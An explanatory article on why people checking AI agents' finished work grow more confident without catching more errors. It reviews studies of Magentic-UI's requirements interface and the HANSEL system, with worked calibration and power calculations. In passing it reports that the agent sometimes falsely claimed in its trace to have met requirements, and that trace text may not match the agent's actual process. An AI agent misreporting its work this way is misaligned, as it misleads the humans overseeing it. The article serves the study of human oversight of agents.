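# Why human confidence in verifying AI agent output can rise without accuracy improving

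## Checking an agent's work, and how confidence is compared with accuracy

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms and running code, and then returns a result. Someone has to decide whether that result is good enough to use, and designers build displays to help them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested one such display and found that it made people more confident in their judgments without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

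One task in the research concerned a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who expect to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They want to know how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The agent, Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI, looks up the prices in a web browser, calculates the saving and reports it in dollars. In several runs it could not find the price for the five-year-old, so it used an estimate and carried on.

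If D is the price of one day's tickets for the whole family and P is the price of the passes, the saving is 4 × D − P. An error of 3 dollars in the estimate of the child's ticket price therefore changes the answer by 12 dollars. The answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, and a saving based on an estimate looks the same on the screen as one based on a published price.

The family would have to look at the trace to find the estimate. The trace is the record of the agent's plan, actions, reasoning text and screenshots that the system shows to the user. Post-hoc verification means deciding, after the agent has finished, whether its result is correct. It differs from supervision during the run, when a person might edit the plan, approve a purchase or take over the browser.

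A person who checks a single factual answer can often compare one claim with one source, but the result of a long task depends on every step that feeds into it. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time, errors are independent, and the answer needs all ten steps, the answer will be right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If one step is wrong, a checker who opens three of the ten at random has a 30 percent chance of opening that one. Opening all ten can take longer than doing the task by hand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that full lists of steps overwhelmed people, while summaries of the overall process could hide a mistake in a single step.

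A list of actions may omit some of what matters. Ticket prices at the aquarium vary by day, and Washington residents can get separate prices, so the agent has to assume a date and a place of residence that the family never mentioned. Other families would want different choices. A trace also omits better pages that the agent never visited. A language model writes much of the text in the trace, and that text does not always match the process that produced the result.

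### The four outcomes of a verdict

In the simplest form of post-hoc verification, a person judges whether an output is correct, yes or no. The person can accept a correct output, reject a correct output (a false rejection), reject an incorrect output (a detected error) or accept an incorrect output (a false acceptance). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Error detection is the share of incorrect outputs that the person rejects.

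The counts below are invented. They describe a person who checks 20 outputs, half of them incorrect, with each of three displays.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Correct outputs rejected (false rejections) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected (detected errors) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted (false acceptances) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
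| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Error detection | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Accuracy is ten points higher with display B than with display A, but only because the person rejects fewer correct outputs. They still accept half of the wrong ones. With display C, the person accepts more correct outputs and more wrong ones, so accuracy is the same as with A even though error detection falls to 30 percent. Accuracy also depends on how often the agent is right. If it is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts everything without looking is 90 percent accurate and detects no errors.

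Translation researchers separate the two kinds of mistake for the same reason. Chen, Ren and Guo (2026), in *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, gave people translated segments to revise, some with errors and some acceptable, and counted missed errors separately from needless changes. People were more likely to miss errors when a label attributed the translation to an expert, and more likely to make needless changes when it named a fellow student. The translations were the same in both cases, and a single accuracy score could have hidden the difference.

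### Two measures of confidence

Confidence here means how sure a person is of their own verdict, so someone who is certain that an output is wrong has high confidence. In some studies, people instead estimate the probability that the machine's answer is correct. Someone who estimates 0.2 and therefore rejects the answer has a confidence of 0.8 in the rejection.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review methods for measuring how well people judge their own performance. They distinguish a person's general level of confidence from the ability to tell one's right judgements from one's wrong ones, and warn that researchers often conflate the two. When people state confidence as a probability, the general level can be compared directly with performance:

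*Calibration gap = mean stated probability of being right − share of verdicts that are right*

Here, "calibration gap" means people's confidence in their verdicts minus how often those verdicts are right. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative gap is underconfidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the term for the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's internal confidence.

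The other property is discrimination of confidence, meaning how far a person's confidence is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* computes it as a difference between two averages:

*Discrimination = mean confidence in right verdicts − mean confidence in wrong verdicts*

An alternative is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To calculate it, one pairs every right verdict with every wrong verdict:

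*Area = pairs in which the right verdict has the higher confidence ÷ (number of right verdicts × number of wrong verdicts)*

Tied pairs usually count as half. The measure is named after the area it equals, which lies under a graph called the receiver operating characteristic curve. A value of 1 means that every right verdict has a higher confidence rating than every wrong one, and random ratings would give 0.5.

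The next table applies these measures to ten invented verdicts, six right and four wrong. The first column shows the person's starting confidence. In the second, the person is surer of every verdict by the same amount, and in the third, surer of only the wrong verdicts.

| Invented verdicts | Starting point | Surer of everything | Surer when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right verdicts | 0.85, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 |
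| Confidence in the four wrong verdicts | 0.90, 0.65, 0.55, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Mean confidence in all ten | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Share right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Calibration gap | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Difference in mean confidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Area | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

At the starting point, mean confidence is 0.71 and the share of right verdicts is 0.60, so the gap is 0.11. Mean confidence is 0.75 for right verdicts and 0.65 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.10. To calculate the area, each of the six right verdicts is paired with each of the four wrong ones, giving 24 pairs. The wrong verdict at 0.90 ranks above all six right ones, the wrong verdict at 0.65 ranks below four of them, and the other two rank below all six. The right verdict therefore ranks higher in 0 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 of the 24 pairs, so the area is 0.67.

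The person in the second column has the largest calibration gap, but their doubts are still of some use because they feel least sure of the same verdicts as before. In the third column the gap is smaller, but confidence no longer indicates which verdicts to recheck. Good calibration does not remove this problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of a language model whose confidence is well calibrated on average and has an area of 0.71. Withholding the model's least confident answers until the error rate falls from 25 to 5 percent also discards 52 percent of the correct answers.

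The two measures of discrimination can disagree. Fleming and Lau describe an imaginary person who is right 60 percent of the time, and who is 90 percent confident in every right answer and 80 percent confident in every wrong one. The difference in means is only 0.10, as at the starting point in the table, but the area is 1 because every right answer outranks every wrong one. Despite this perfect discrimination, the person is badly overconfident, with a calibration gap of 0.26.

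Each measure also has a limitation. A person who is 20 points overconfident on half of the tasks and 20 points underconfident on the rest has a calibration gap of zero. Steyvers and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping judgements into bands of similar confidence, then averaging the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands, with larger bands counting for more. Their measure captures both overconfidence and underconfidence but doesn't show which is greater. The area tends to rise when a task gets easier, as Fleming and Lau point out. A person who can only guess cannot tell which guesses were right. If one display leads to more accurate verdicts than another, discrimination may therefore improve somewhat for that reason alone.

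### What a rating from 1 to 7 can show

Many experiments do not ask for probabilities. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the result was correct, yes or no, and then how confident they were in that answer on a scale from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 7 ("Extremely confident"). Fleming and Lau note that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right.

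The same confidence rating can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different tasks. In a memory study by Tekin and Roediger (2017), *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence...*, students studied words or faces and later said which items they had seen before. When they gave the top rating of 4 out of 4 to a claim that they had seen an item, they were right 87 percent of the time with words and 97 percent of the time with faces. Still, higher ratings went with higher accuracy on every scale in the study, from 4 points to 100.

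Converting ratings into probabilities does not solve the problem, because it requires assuming what the bottom of the scale means. If 1 means a probability of 0 and 7 means certainty, a rating of 4 becomes 0.50. But a person who guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time when both answers are equally likely, so 1 could just as well mean 0.50, which would make a rating of 4 equal 0.75. If someone gives ratings of 4 and is right 60 percent of the time, the first conversion shows underconfidence of 10 percentage points and the second shows overconfidence of 15.

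Ratings can still show that reported confidence has risen relative to performance. This happens when people give higher ratings with a new display while their share of right verdicts stays the same, provided that they use the scale in the same way with both displays. The rise does not establish that they have become overconfident, because they may have been too unsure before, and some of it would then be a correction. Ratings can also show a loss of discrimination, in which the ratings of wrong verdicts rise towards those of right ones. That is harder to explain by earlier underconfidence. The area suits such data better than the difference in means, because it uses only the order of the ratings and does not assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. *Measuring metacognitive performance* adds that a person's general preference for high or low ratings does not affect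 the area. A 7-point scale cannot give the size of a calibration gap. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list the scale among their study's limitations and call for a more nuanced measure.

### Reliance and confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. For a yes/no verdict, this is the same as accuracy.

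Usage of the terms "automation bias" and "overreliance" varies. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues treat them as one phenomenon in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, but it is useful to separate automation bias, which is a way of deciding, from overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output. A person who follows an aid without thinking shows automation bias even when the aid is right. Someone who carefully reads the whole trace but misses the estimate for the child's ticket has accepted a wrong output without automation bias.

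The habit is also harder to measure when someone returns to an agent's finished work, because they usually have no first answer of their own. Fregosi and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles alone before showing them advice from a simulated AI system, then compared how often people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Without a first answer, people's verdicts can still show overreliance, but finding the reasons for it requires other evidence, such as what they say or which parts of the trace they open. Fregosi and colleagues also include confidence in their score for appropriate reliance. If the person and the system are both wrong, the case still counts in the person's favour when their confidence falls. That makes sense for a summary score, but comparing confidence with accuracy requires measuring them separately.

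Overreliance and misplaced confidence should be kept separate because a person can accept an output while doubting it. One participant who tried the aquarium task noticed that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose and decided to trust it anyway. In the later controlled experiment, participants who accepted incorrect outputs with the ordinary display rated their confidence in those verdicts at 3.64 out of 7 on average, a little below the middle of the scale. People may accept a doubtful answer because little depends on it or because checking further would be more trouble than a mistake. Accepting a wrong answer despite such doubts is overreliance, but not misplaced confidence. A family may still look up the child's price before buying the passes if it doubts the figure, but has little reason to if it feels sure.

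## The controlled experiment in which confidence rose and error detection did not

In a preprint posted on 18 February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe three studies of people checking Magentic-UI's work. In the first two, the researchers watched people use the existing display and then try three draft replacements. The third was a controlled experiment that compared the existing display with a new one they developed from the most successful draft.

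The twelve participants all worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. None had taken part in the earlier studies. They had to imagine that they had given the agent a task, left it to work and come back to a finished result. Each person judged eight such results, four with each display. This produced 48 verdicts per display, 24 on correct results and 24 on incorrect ones.

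### The tasks and the two displays

The questions came from AssistantBench, a collection of web research tasks with known answers. The researchers favoured questions that took more than one screenshot to settle, and used real runs of Magentic-UI with OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time. They divided the eight tasks into two sets of four and showed each participant one set with the ordinary display and the other with the new display, so nobody judged the same output twice. They balanced the combinations of set and display across participants.

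The four incorrect outputs were as follows, with the questions shortened.

| Question | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which Fidelity international emerging markets fund without transaction fees rose least between May 2019 and May 2024? | FEDDX | FPADX |
| What is the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours that is available on Vudu? | No film fits | *Nosferatu the Vampyre* |
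| Which Apple directors did not hold C-suite positions at their companies when they joined the board? | Susan L. Wagner | Wanda Austin, Ronald D. Sugar and Sue Wagner |
| How much would four adults and a student save with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art over five visits? | $195 | $265 |

Two of these errors are omissions, so a checker cannot catch them just by confirming what the agent reported. The agent correctly named one Apple director but left out two others who belong in the answer. In the film task, the checker has to find a film that the agent missed or wrongly ruled out.

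The ordinary display showed the task, the final answer and Magentic-UI's existing trace, with icons linking steps to their screenshots. The researchers removed the chat and the live browser view because the agent had already finished, and they added a magnifying glass for the screenshots.

The new display, the requirements-and-assumptions interface, kept the full trace and added a guide to it. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, and people can usually write it down before the agent starts. For example, a search for the price of a Friday train ticket has to cover Friday trains. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as whether a museum membership should include guests. The interface listed both under the agent's answer, each with a short explanation.

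The interface marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Icons next to each requirement and assumption linked to screenshots, text or code, with the relevant passage highlighted. Clicking on a highlighted passage showed which requirement it concerned. The interface also briefly summarised the agent's route and linked to the websites it had visited.

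The researchers prepared the requirements, assumptions, marks and highlights by hand. This made it a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people do work that a finished product would have to automate. The researchers followed the agent's own account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. The marks made the agent's claims easier to read but did not indicate whether they were true.

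Participants could use a web browser without restrictions with either display. Each task had a soft limit of five minutes, after which an on-screen timer turned red. If participants didn't notice, the experimenter gently reminded them. After giving their verdict and confidence rating, they wrote down their reasons. The recorded time ends with the verdict.

### The published results

With the new interface, participants were right slightly more often, took slightly less time and gave higher confidence ratings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report the results separately for some types of verdict.

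| | Ordinary display | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all verdicts | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Time, detected errors | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, detected errors | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
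| Confidence, false acceptances | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, correct outputs accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, set out the method that the study used. When both groups have the same number of observations, the calculation is:

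*g = J × (mean with new interface − mean with ordinary display) ÷ S*

Here S is the square root of the average of the two groups' squared standard deviations, and J is a correction for small samples. For false acceptances, the standard deviations are 1.63 and 0.98, so S is 1.34. The difference in means is 1.18, or 0.88 standard deviations. With 22 ratings in total (a number reconstructed below), J is 0.96 and g is 0.85.

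The researchers classify an effect of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The gain in accuracy is below 0.2, and they describe it as not meaningful. The rise in confidence is medium overall and large for false acceptances. The saving in time is largest for detected errors, which is why the researchers write in the abstract that the interface helps people find errors faster. But the interval for that saving includes zero, as do all the other intervals in the table except the one for confidence in false acceptances.

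The effect sizes for all verdicts are not on the same scale as those for particular types of verdict. Overall confidence rose by 0.44 points, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the effect size would be 0.27, half the published 0.56. The overall effect sizes for accuracy and time are also about twice what the spread of individual verdicts implies. The researchers probably averaged each participant's four verdicts first, which would make the effect sizes larger because averages vary less than single ratings. On the scale of single ratings, the effect on confidence is 0.27 for all verdicts and 0.85 for false acceptances, a much wider gap than in the published figures.

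### The number of errors people caught

The published results give averages for each type of verdict but not the number of each type. These counts can be worked out, and figures based on them in the rest of this section are reconstructions.

An accuracy of 77.1 percent means 37 of the 48 verdicts with the new interface were right. The published results contain no false rejections with this interface, so participants must have accepted all 24 correct outputs. The other 13 right verdicts were detected errors, so participants accepted the remaining 11 incorrect outputs.

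With the ordinary display, participants gave 35 right verdicts. Their confidence ratings for false rejections had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which matches one rating of 1 and one of 2. Two false rejections would mean that participants accepted the other 22 correct outputs. The remaining right verdicts would then again be 13 detected errors, with 11 false acceptances as before.

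These counts are consistent with the published overall means. For the ordinary display, the ratings add up to 46 for detected errors, 40 for false acceptances, 3 for false rejections and 111 for correct acceptances. Dividing the total of 200 by 48 gives the published mean of 4.17. With the new interface, the total is 221, which gives the published 4.60. The counts also reproduce the mean times of 233 and 221 seconds.

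| Reconstructed from the published results | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 | 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected (false rejections) | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected (detected errors) | 13 | 13 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted (false acceptances) | 11 | 11 |
| Error detection | 54% | 54% |
| Mean confidence on correct outputs | 4.75 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence on incorrect outputs | 3.58 | 4.50 |
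| Mean confidence in right verdicts | 4.49 | 4.54 |
| Mean confidence in wrong verdicts | 3.31 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. Accuracy rose only because two false rejections disappeared. The participants who made them had reported low confidence in those verdicts, with ratings of 1 and 2. Avoiding false rejections can save people from redoing correct work, but it does not help them catch wrong answers.

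Participants spent 556 fewer seconds in total on the 48 tasks with the new interface, including 535 fewer on the 13 errors they detected. They also spent 191 fewer seconds on errors they accepted as correct, but 170 more on correct outputs. The interface may therefore have helped people find errors faster when they would have found them anyway, without helping them catch errors they would have missed.

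### Which verdicts people became surer of

The rise in confidence came entirely from the incorrect outputs. The total of the confidence ratings for verdicts on these outputs was 22 points higher with the new interface, while the total for correct outputs was one point lower. Of the 22 extra points, 9 came from detected errors and 13 from false acceptances.

The 9-point change is welcome because a person who is surer of having found an error is more likely to act on it, for example by sending the task back to the agent. People who correctly rejected an output rated their confidence at an average of only 3.54 with the ordinary display, between "Somewhat confident" and "Moderately confident", and 4.23 with the new interface.

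The other 13 points were unwarranted. Among people who missed an error and accepted the output, confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82, close to "Quite confident". Both groups became more confident while error detection stayed at 54 percent, so confidence on incorrect outputs rose relative to performance.

With the new interface, people were also no longer more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. On average, they rated their confidence 1.18 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones with the ordinary display, but 0.28 points lower with the new interface. Part of this change comes from the two false rejections with very low ratings, which occurred only with the ordinary display. Without them, confidence with that display would still be 0.85 points higher for right verdicts.

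This matters to a supervisor who cannot recheck everything and relies on checkers to report when they are unsure. Suppose the supervisor sends back every verdict with a confidence rating of 3 or lower. Because each rating is a whole number from 1 to 7, we can use the published means and standard deviations to calculate an upper limit on how many mistaken verdicts this rule could catch.

With the new interface, at most two of the 11 false acceptances had ratings of 3 or lower. The 11 ratings sum to 53 and their squares to 265, so their squared distances from 5 sum to 10. Each rating of 3 or lower contributes at least 4 to that sum, so there can't be more than two. The same kind of calculation for the ordinary display gives between three and eight such ratings among its 11 false acceptances. The two false rejections were also rated 3 or lower.

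| Rechecking every verdict rated 3 or lower | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken verdicts before the recheck | 13 | 11 |
| Mistaken verdicts sent back | 5 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Mistaken verdicts that remain if the recheck is perfect | 3 to 8 | 9 to 11 |

With the new interface, the supervisor would start with two fewer mistakes but end with more. This comparison leaves out the effort of rechecking, and the rule could send back more correct verdicts with one display than with the other. The supervisor could instead recheck a fixed number of verdicts, starting with the least confident. With the new interface, much of that effort would still tend to go into confirming that people had been right to reject an output, because detected errors had the lowest average confidence of any group.

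### How much weight the result can bear

The finding that error detection did not change is uncertain because the experiment was small. Treating the 24 verdicts on incorrect outputs as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about −28 to +28 percentage points for the difference in error detection. The new interface could have substantially improved or worsened error detection and still produced 13 detected errors out of 24. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the study's limited statistical power and report effect sizes and intervals for that reason.

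The experiment also had only four incorrect outputs, and about half of the participants judged each one with each display. The 54 percent is therefore an average over four mistakes. An interface that highlights the agent's assumptions may be more useful for a wrong ticket price than for a director missing from a list. With four errors, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the display and how much to the choice of tasks.

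The interval for the rise in confidence in false acceptances, 0.01 to 1.88, may also be inaccurate. It was calculated with Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau's method, which assumes that the ratings are independent. But each participant judged two incorrect outputs with each display, so the 11 false acceptances per display came from between six and 11 people. Some people habitually give high ratings, and anyone who missed both errors counts twice. The same people may also appear in both groups, which could make the comparison more precise than the calculation assumes. The true interval might be wider or narrower, but if it were even slightly wider, it could include zero.

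Even with independent ratings, whether the interval excludes zero depends on the method. An ordinary t-test on the 22 ratings gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pivoting method constructs an interval from every effect that would produce a result this extreme, in the same direction, at least 2.5 percent of the time. If the true effect were zero, a result at least this large would occur about 2.6 percent of the time, so this interval would include zero. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau originally advised against the pivoting method, but in *Erratum to Appendix C of "A review of effect sizes"* (2020) they traced part of their criticism to a plotting error and viewed the method more favourably.

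The confidence result for false acceptances is also one of nine effects for which the researchers give an interval. If there were no real effects and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one interval excluding zero. The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but one interval in nine that narrowly excludes zero is weak evidence on its own.

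Another difficulty is that people's answers determine which cases count as false acceptances. If the new interface helped three hesitant people notice an error they would otherwise have accepted, but led three others to accept an error they would otherwise have caught, there would still be 11 false acceptances. Average confidence in this group could rise because the hesitant people had left it, even if nobody who remained had become more confident.

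Comparing all verdicts on incorrect outputs avoids this problem, because the researchers decided in advance which outputs were incorrect. Mean confidence on these outputs rose by 0.92 points, from 3.58 to 4.50. If the verdicts are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 1.8 points. This result is also borderline, but it is better evidence that people became surer when the agent was wrong, because it does not depend on which errors they caught.

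Ratings for correct outputs did not rise with the more polished display, which suggests that people were not simply using higher numbers for everything. But there were so few ratings that chance differences between people and tasks could have hidden a small general increase.

Two of the intervals for all verdicts, those for overall confidence and time, may overstate the uncertainty. The method for paired data takes into account how closely each person's results with one display match their results with the other. With 12 people, the published formula gives an interval at most about 3 standard deviations wide, but the interval for overall confidence spans 3.7 and the one for time spans 3.2. All intervals of this kind are also unreliable in small samples. Fitts (2025), in *Bootstrap BCa confidence intervals for a standardized mean difference*, explains that they require the true correlation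 between the paired results, and that using the sample correlation introduces a bias, most notably with fewer than 50 pairs.

### Browser access and the green check marks

Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest may have evened out accuracy between the two displays. Someone who looks up the museum's prices and recalculates the saving can reject the agent's $195 without relying on either display. If enough participants did this, a real advantage of one display would be hard to see in their verdicts.

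The suggestion is plausible, but we can't infer from it which display would work better without the browser. People might catch more errors with the new interface, because its list of assumptions would be some of the only help they had. They might also catch fewer, because they would have to rely more on marks that repeated the agent's claims. Several participants said they would put less effort into checking in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Participants also knew that their job was to judge whether the result was correct. Error detection may therefore be lower in ordinary use than the 54 percent found here.

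Confidence may also have risen because people could see the agent's sources for themselves. Both groups had a browser, but only the new interface had links to the websites the agent had used. Feeling surer after seeing a source would be reasonable where the source contained the error, but less so where the agent had stopped searching too early, as in the film task.

The researchers point to the green check marks as a possible explanation. The marks are highly visible, and the researchers note that some wrongly showed requirements as met. The experiment could not test this explanation, because the new interface introduced the marks together with the highlighting, the links, the summary and the list of assumptions. Isolating the effect of the marks would require comparing the full interface with a version that lists the same requirements without them.

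## Two further experiments with agents: live evidence pages and shared planning

A screenshot shows what an agent saw, but the person checking the agent's work can't change the search or scroll to the next result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a system of the same name that reopens the agent's pages as live websites. People worked faster with it and felt much more confident in their answers. They were also right slightly more often, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

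### How HANSEL selects and rebuilds pages

One task was to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student on Apartments.com. The agent applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, but it searched Highland Park instead of Detroit. HANSEL reopens the results page with the filter and sorting in place and highlights the relevant parts in red. A user who spots the wrong city can type in "Detroit" and find the right answer without starting again.

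Most of an agent's steps don't help with such a check. The researchers labelled 96 runs on tasks from two public collections, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web. On average, a run had 12.3 steps on 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages showed how the agent reached its answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation such as loading homepages.

HANSEL first converts the agent's log into a list of steps, each with the agent's observation, reasoning and action, and the web address. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit. A language model, GPT-5.4, then receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the grouped steps, and picks the smallest set of pages needed to trace the answer. The model is instructed to leave out blocked pages, repeated information and any plan the agent abandoned. Finally, HANSEL opens the chosen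 pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, and adds the highlights. Users can view the pages side by side or one at a time.

The researchers marked 211 pages as relevant. HANSEL selected 227 pages, including about 182 of those 211, so it missed about 29 relevant pages and added about 45 others. Its precision (the share of selected pages that were relevant) was 80.2 percent, and its recall (the share of relevant pages that it selected) was 86.3 percent.

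These figures measure how well HANSEL retraces the steps that led to the agent's answer, not how well it exposes mistakes. The language model is told that the evidence need not establish that the answer is correct. HANSEL can still expose a mistake in those steps, as with Highland Park. But if an agent gives up on a search that would have led to the right answer, HANSEL is designed to leave that search out, and the user would have to find it in the full list of steps.

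### Results with 14 participants

The 14 participants each did eight tasks, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary chat-style interface that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full list of steps, and participants could also search the web themselves. The agent's answer was wrong in four of the eight tasks. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or replacing it. They then rated their confidence in their submitted answer from 1 to 7.

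The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time when the final answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Mean confidence, all trials (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Right final answers, all trials | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Right final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Right final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
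| Rating of how well the interface helped identify problems (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 4.00 |

Zhang and colleagues found that HANSEL saved about 45 seconds per trial over all 112 trials, after adjusting for differences between tasks and between people. Confidence rose by 1.23 points on a 7-point scale (p < .001). This is almost three times the overall rise that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, also on a 7-point scale, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger.

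Participants believed that HANSEL made errors easier to find. They rated its help in identifying problems 1.43 points higher on a 5-point scale, yet they corrected only two more of the 28 wrong answers. As Zhang and colleagues note, people may give favourable ratings partly to please the researchers.

The higher confidence may be partly justified, since four more final answers were right with HANSEL and people are usually surer when they are right, but this can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if every right answer were rated 7 and every wrong one 1, four more right answers out of 56 would raise the mean by only 0.43 points. The rest of the rise must come from higher ratings for right answers, wrong answers or both.

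Higher ratings would be welcome for right answers, because people had seen better evidence for them, but for wrong answers they would be the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe. The published average doesn't show which answers received the higher ratings. The 56 ratings with HANSEL add up to 339, so the mean confidence in the ten wrong final answers could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 7.

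The accuracy figures are also hard to compare with error detection in other studies, because participants had to correct a wrong answer as well as notice it. Someone who noticed that the agent had searched the wrong city but then chose the wrong apartment counted as a failure, as did someone who accepted the agent's answer. People may therefore have noticed more errors than they corrected. HANSEL could also have increased corrections by making errors easier to fix, even if it didn't help people notice more of them.

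Live pages also make some types of error easier to spot than others. A wrong location or sort order can be visible on the page the agent used, but omissions, such as the missing Apple directors, are harder to notice there.

Recordings of the sessions help explain the time saving. Participants finished half of their successful HANSEL trials without leaving the interface, but only 2 of 42 with the ordinary interface. They often followed the agent's steps in the ordinary interface and repeated them in a separate browser. The researchers analysed these patterns only for trials that ended with a correct answer, so the analysis doesn't explain how people missed errors.

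### No significant effect is different from no effect

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the interfaces (p = .29). If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 29 out of 100 such experiments, but that does not show that they are.

The range of plausible effects is more informative. The statistical model gives a coefficient of 0.71 with a standard error of 0.67. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the best estimate is that HANSEL doubles the odds of success (e^0.71 ≈ 2.0). The 95 percent interval for the coefficient is 0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.67, or −0.60 to 2.02, so HANSEL could multiply the odds by anything from 0.55 to 7.6. The success rate with the ordinary interface was 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, so the true rate with HANSEL could be anywhere from about 62 to 96 percent.

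The uncertainty is even greater for wrong outputs alone. If we treat the trials as independent, the difference of 7 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of about −18 to +32. To show that HANSEL does no harm, researchers would have to decide what loss of error detection would matter and then rule out a loss that large. This experiment can't rule out a loss of 10 points.

A simple calculation shows how large an experiment would have to be. With the ordinary displays in the two web-agent experiments, people rejected or corrected 30 of 52 wrong outputs, or 58 percent. Suppose a better interface raises this to 68 percent. The number of wrong outputs that people would have to judge with each interface is:

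*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ (0.68 − 0.58)² ≈ 360*

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The HANSEL experiment had 28 such trials per interface, which gives only about a 12 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. For an 80 percent chance, error detection would have to rise from 58 to about 89 percent.

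The formula assumes the trials are independent. Testing the same people with both interfaces can reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the differences between people from the comparison.

A change in confidence is much easier to detect. Participants gave a rating on every trial, whether the agent was right or wrong, and the rise with HANSEL was almost five times its standard error. If an interface raised error detection by 10 points and confidence by as much as HANSEL did, an experiment of this size would almost always detect a significant rise in confidence but would miss the gain in error detection about seven times out of eight. Small experiments will therefore often show a rise in confidence without a significant change in accuracy, even when an interface improves both.

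### Taking part in the agent's planning and execution

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran a much larger experiment, with 248 people recruited online. They varied how much participants were involved in the agent's work instead of how participants viewed it afterwards. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, to write a numbered plan and then turn each main step into one action, such as a payment. The actions were all simulated.

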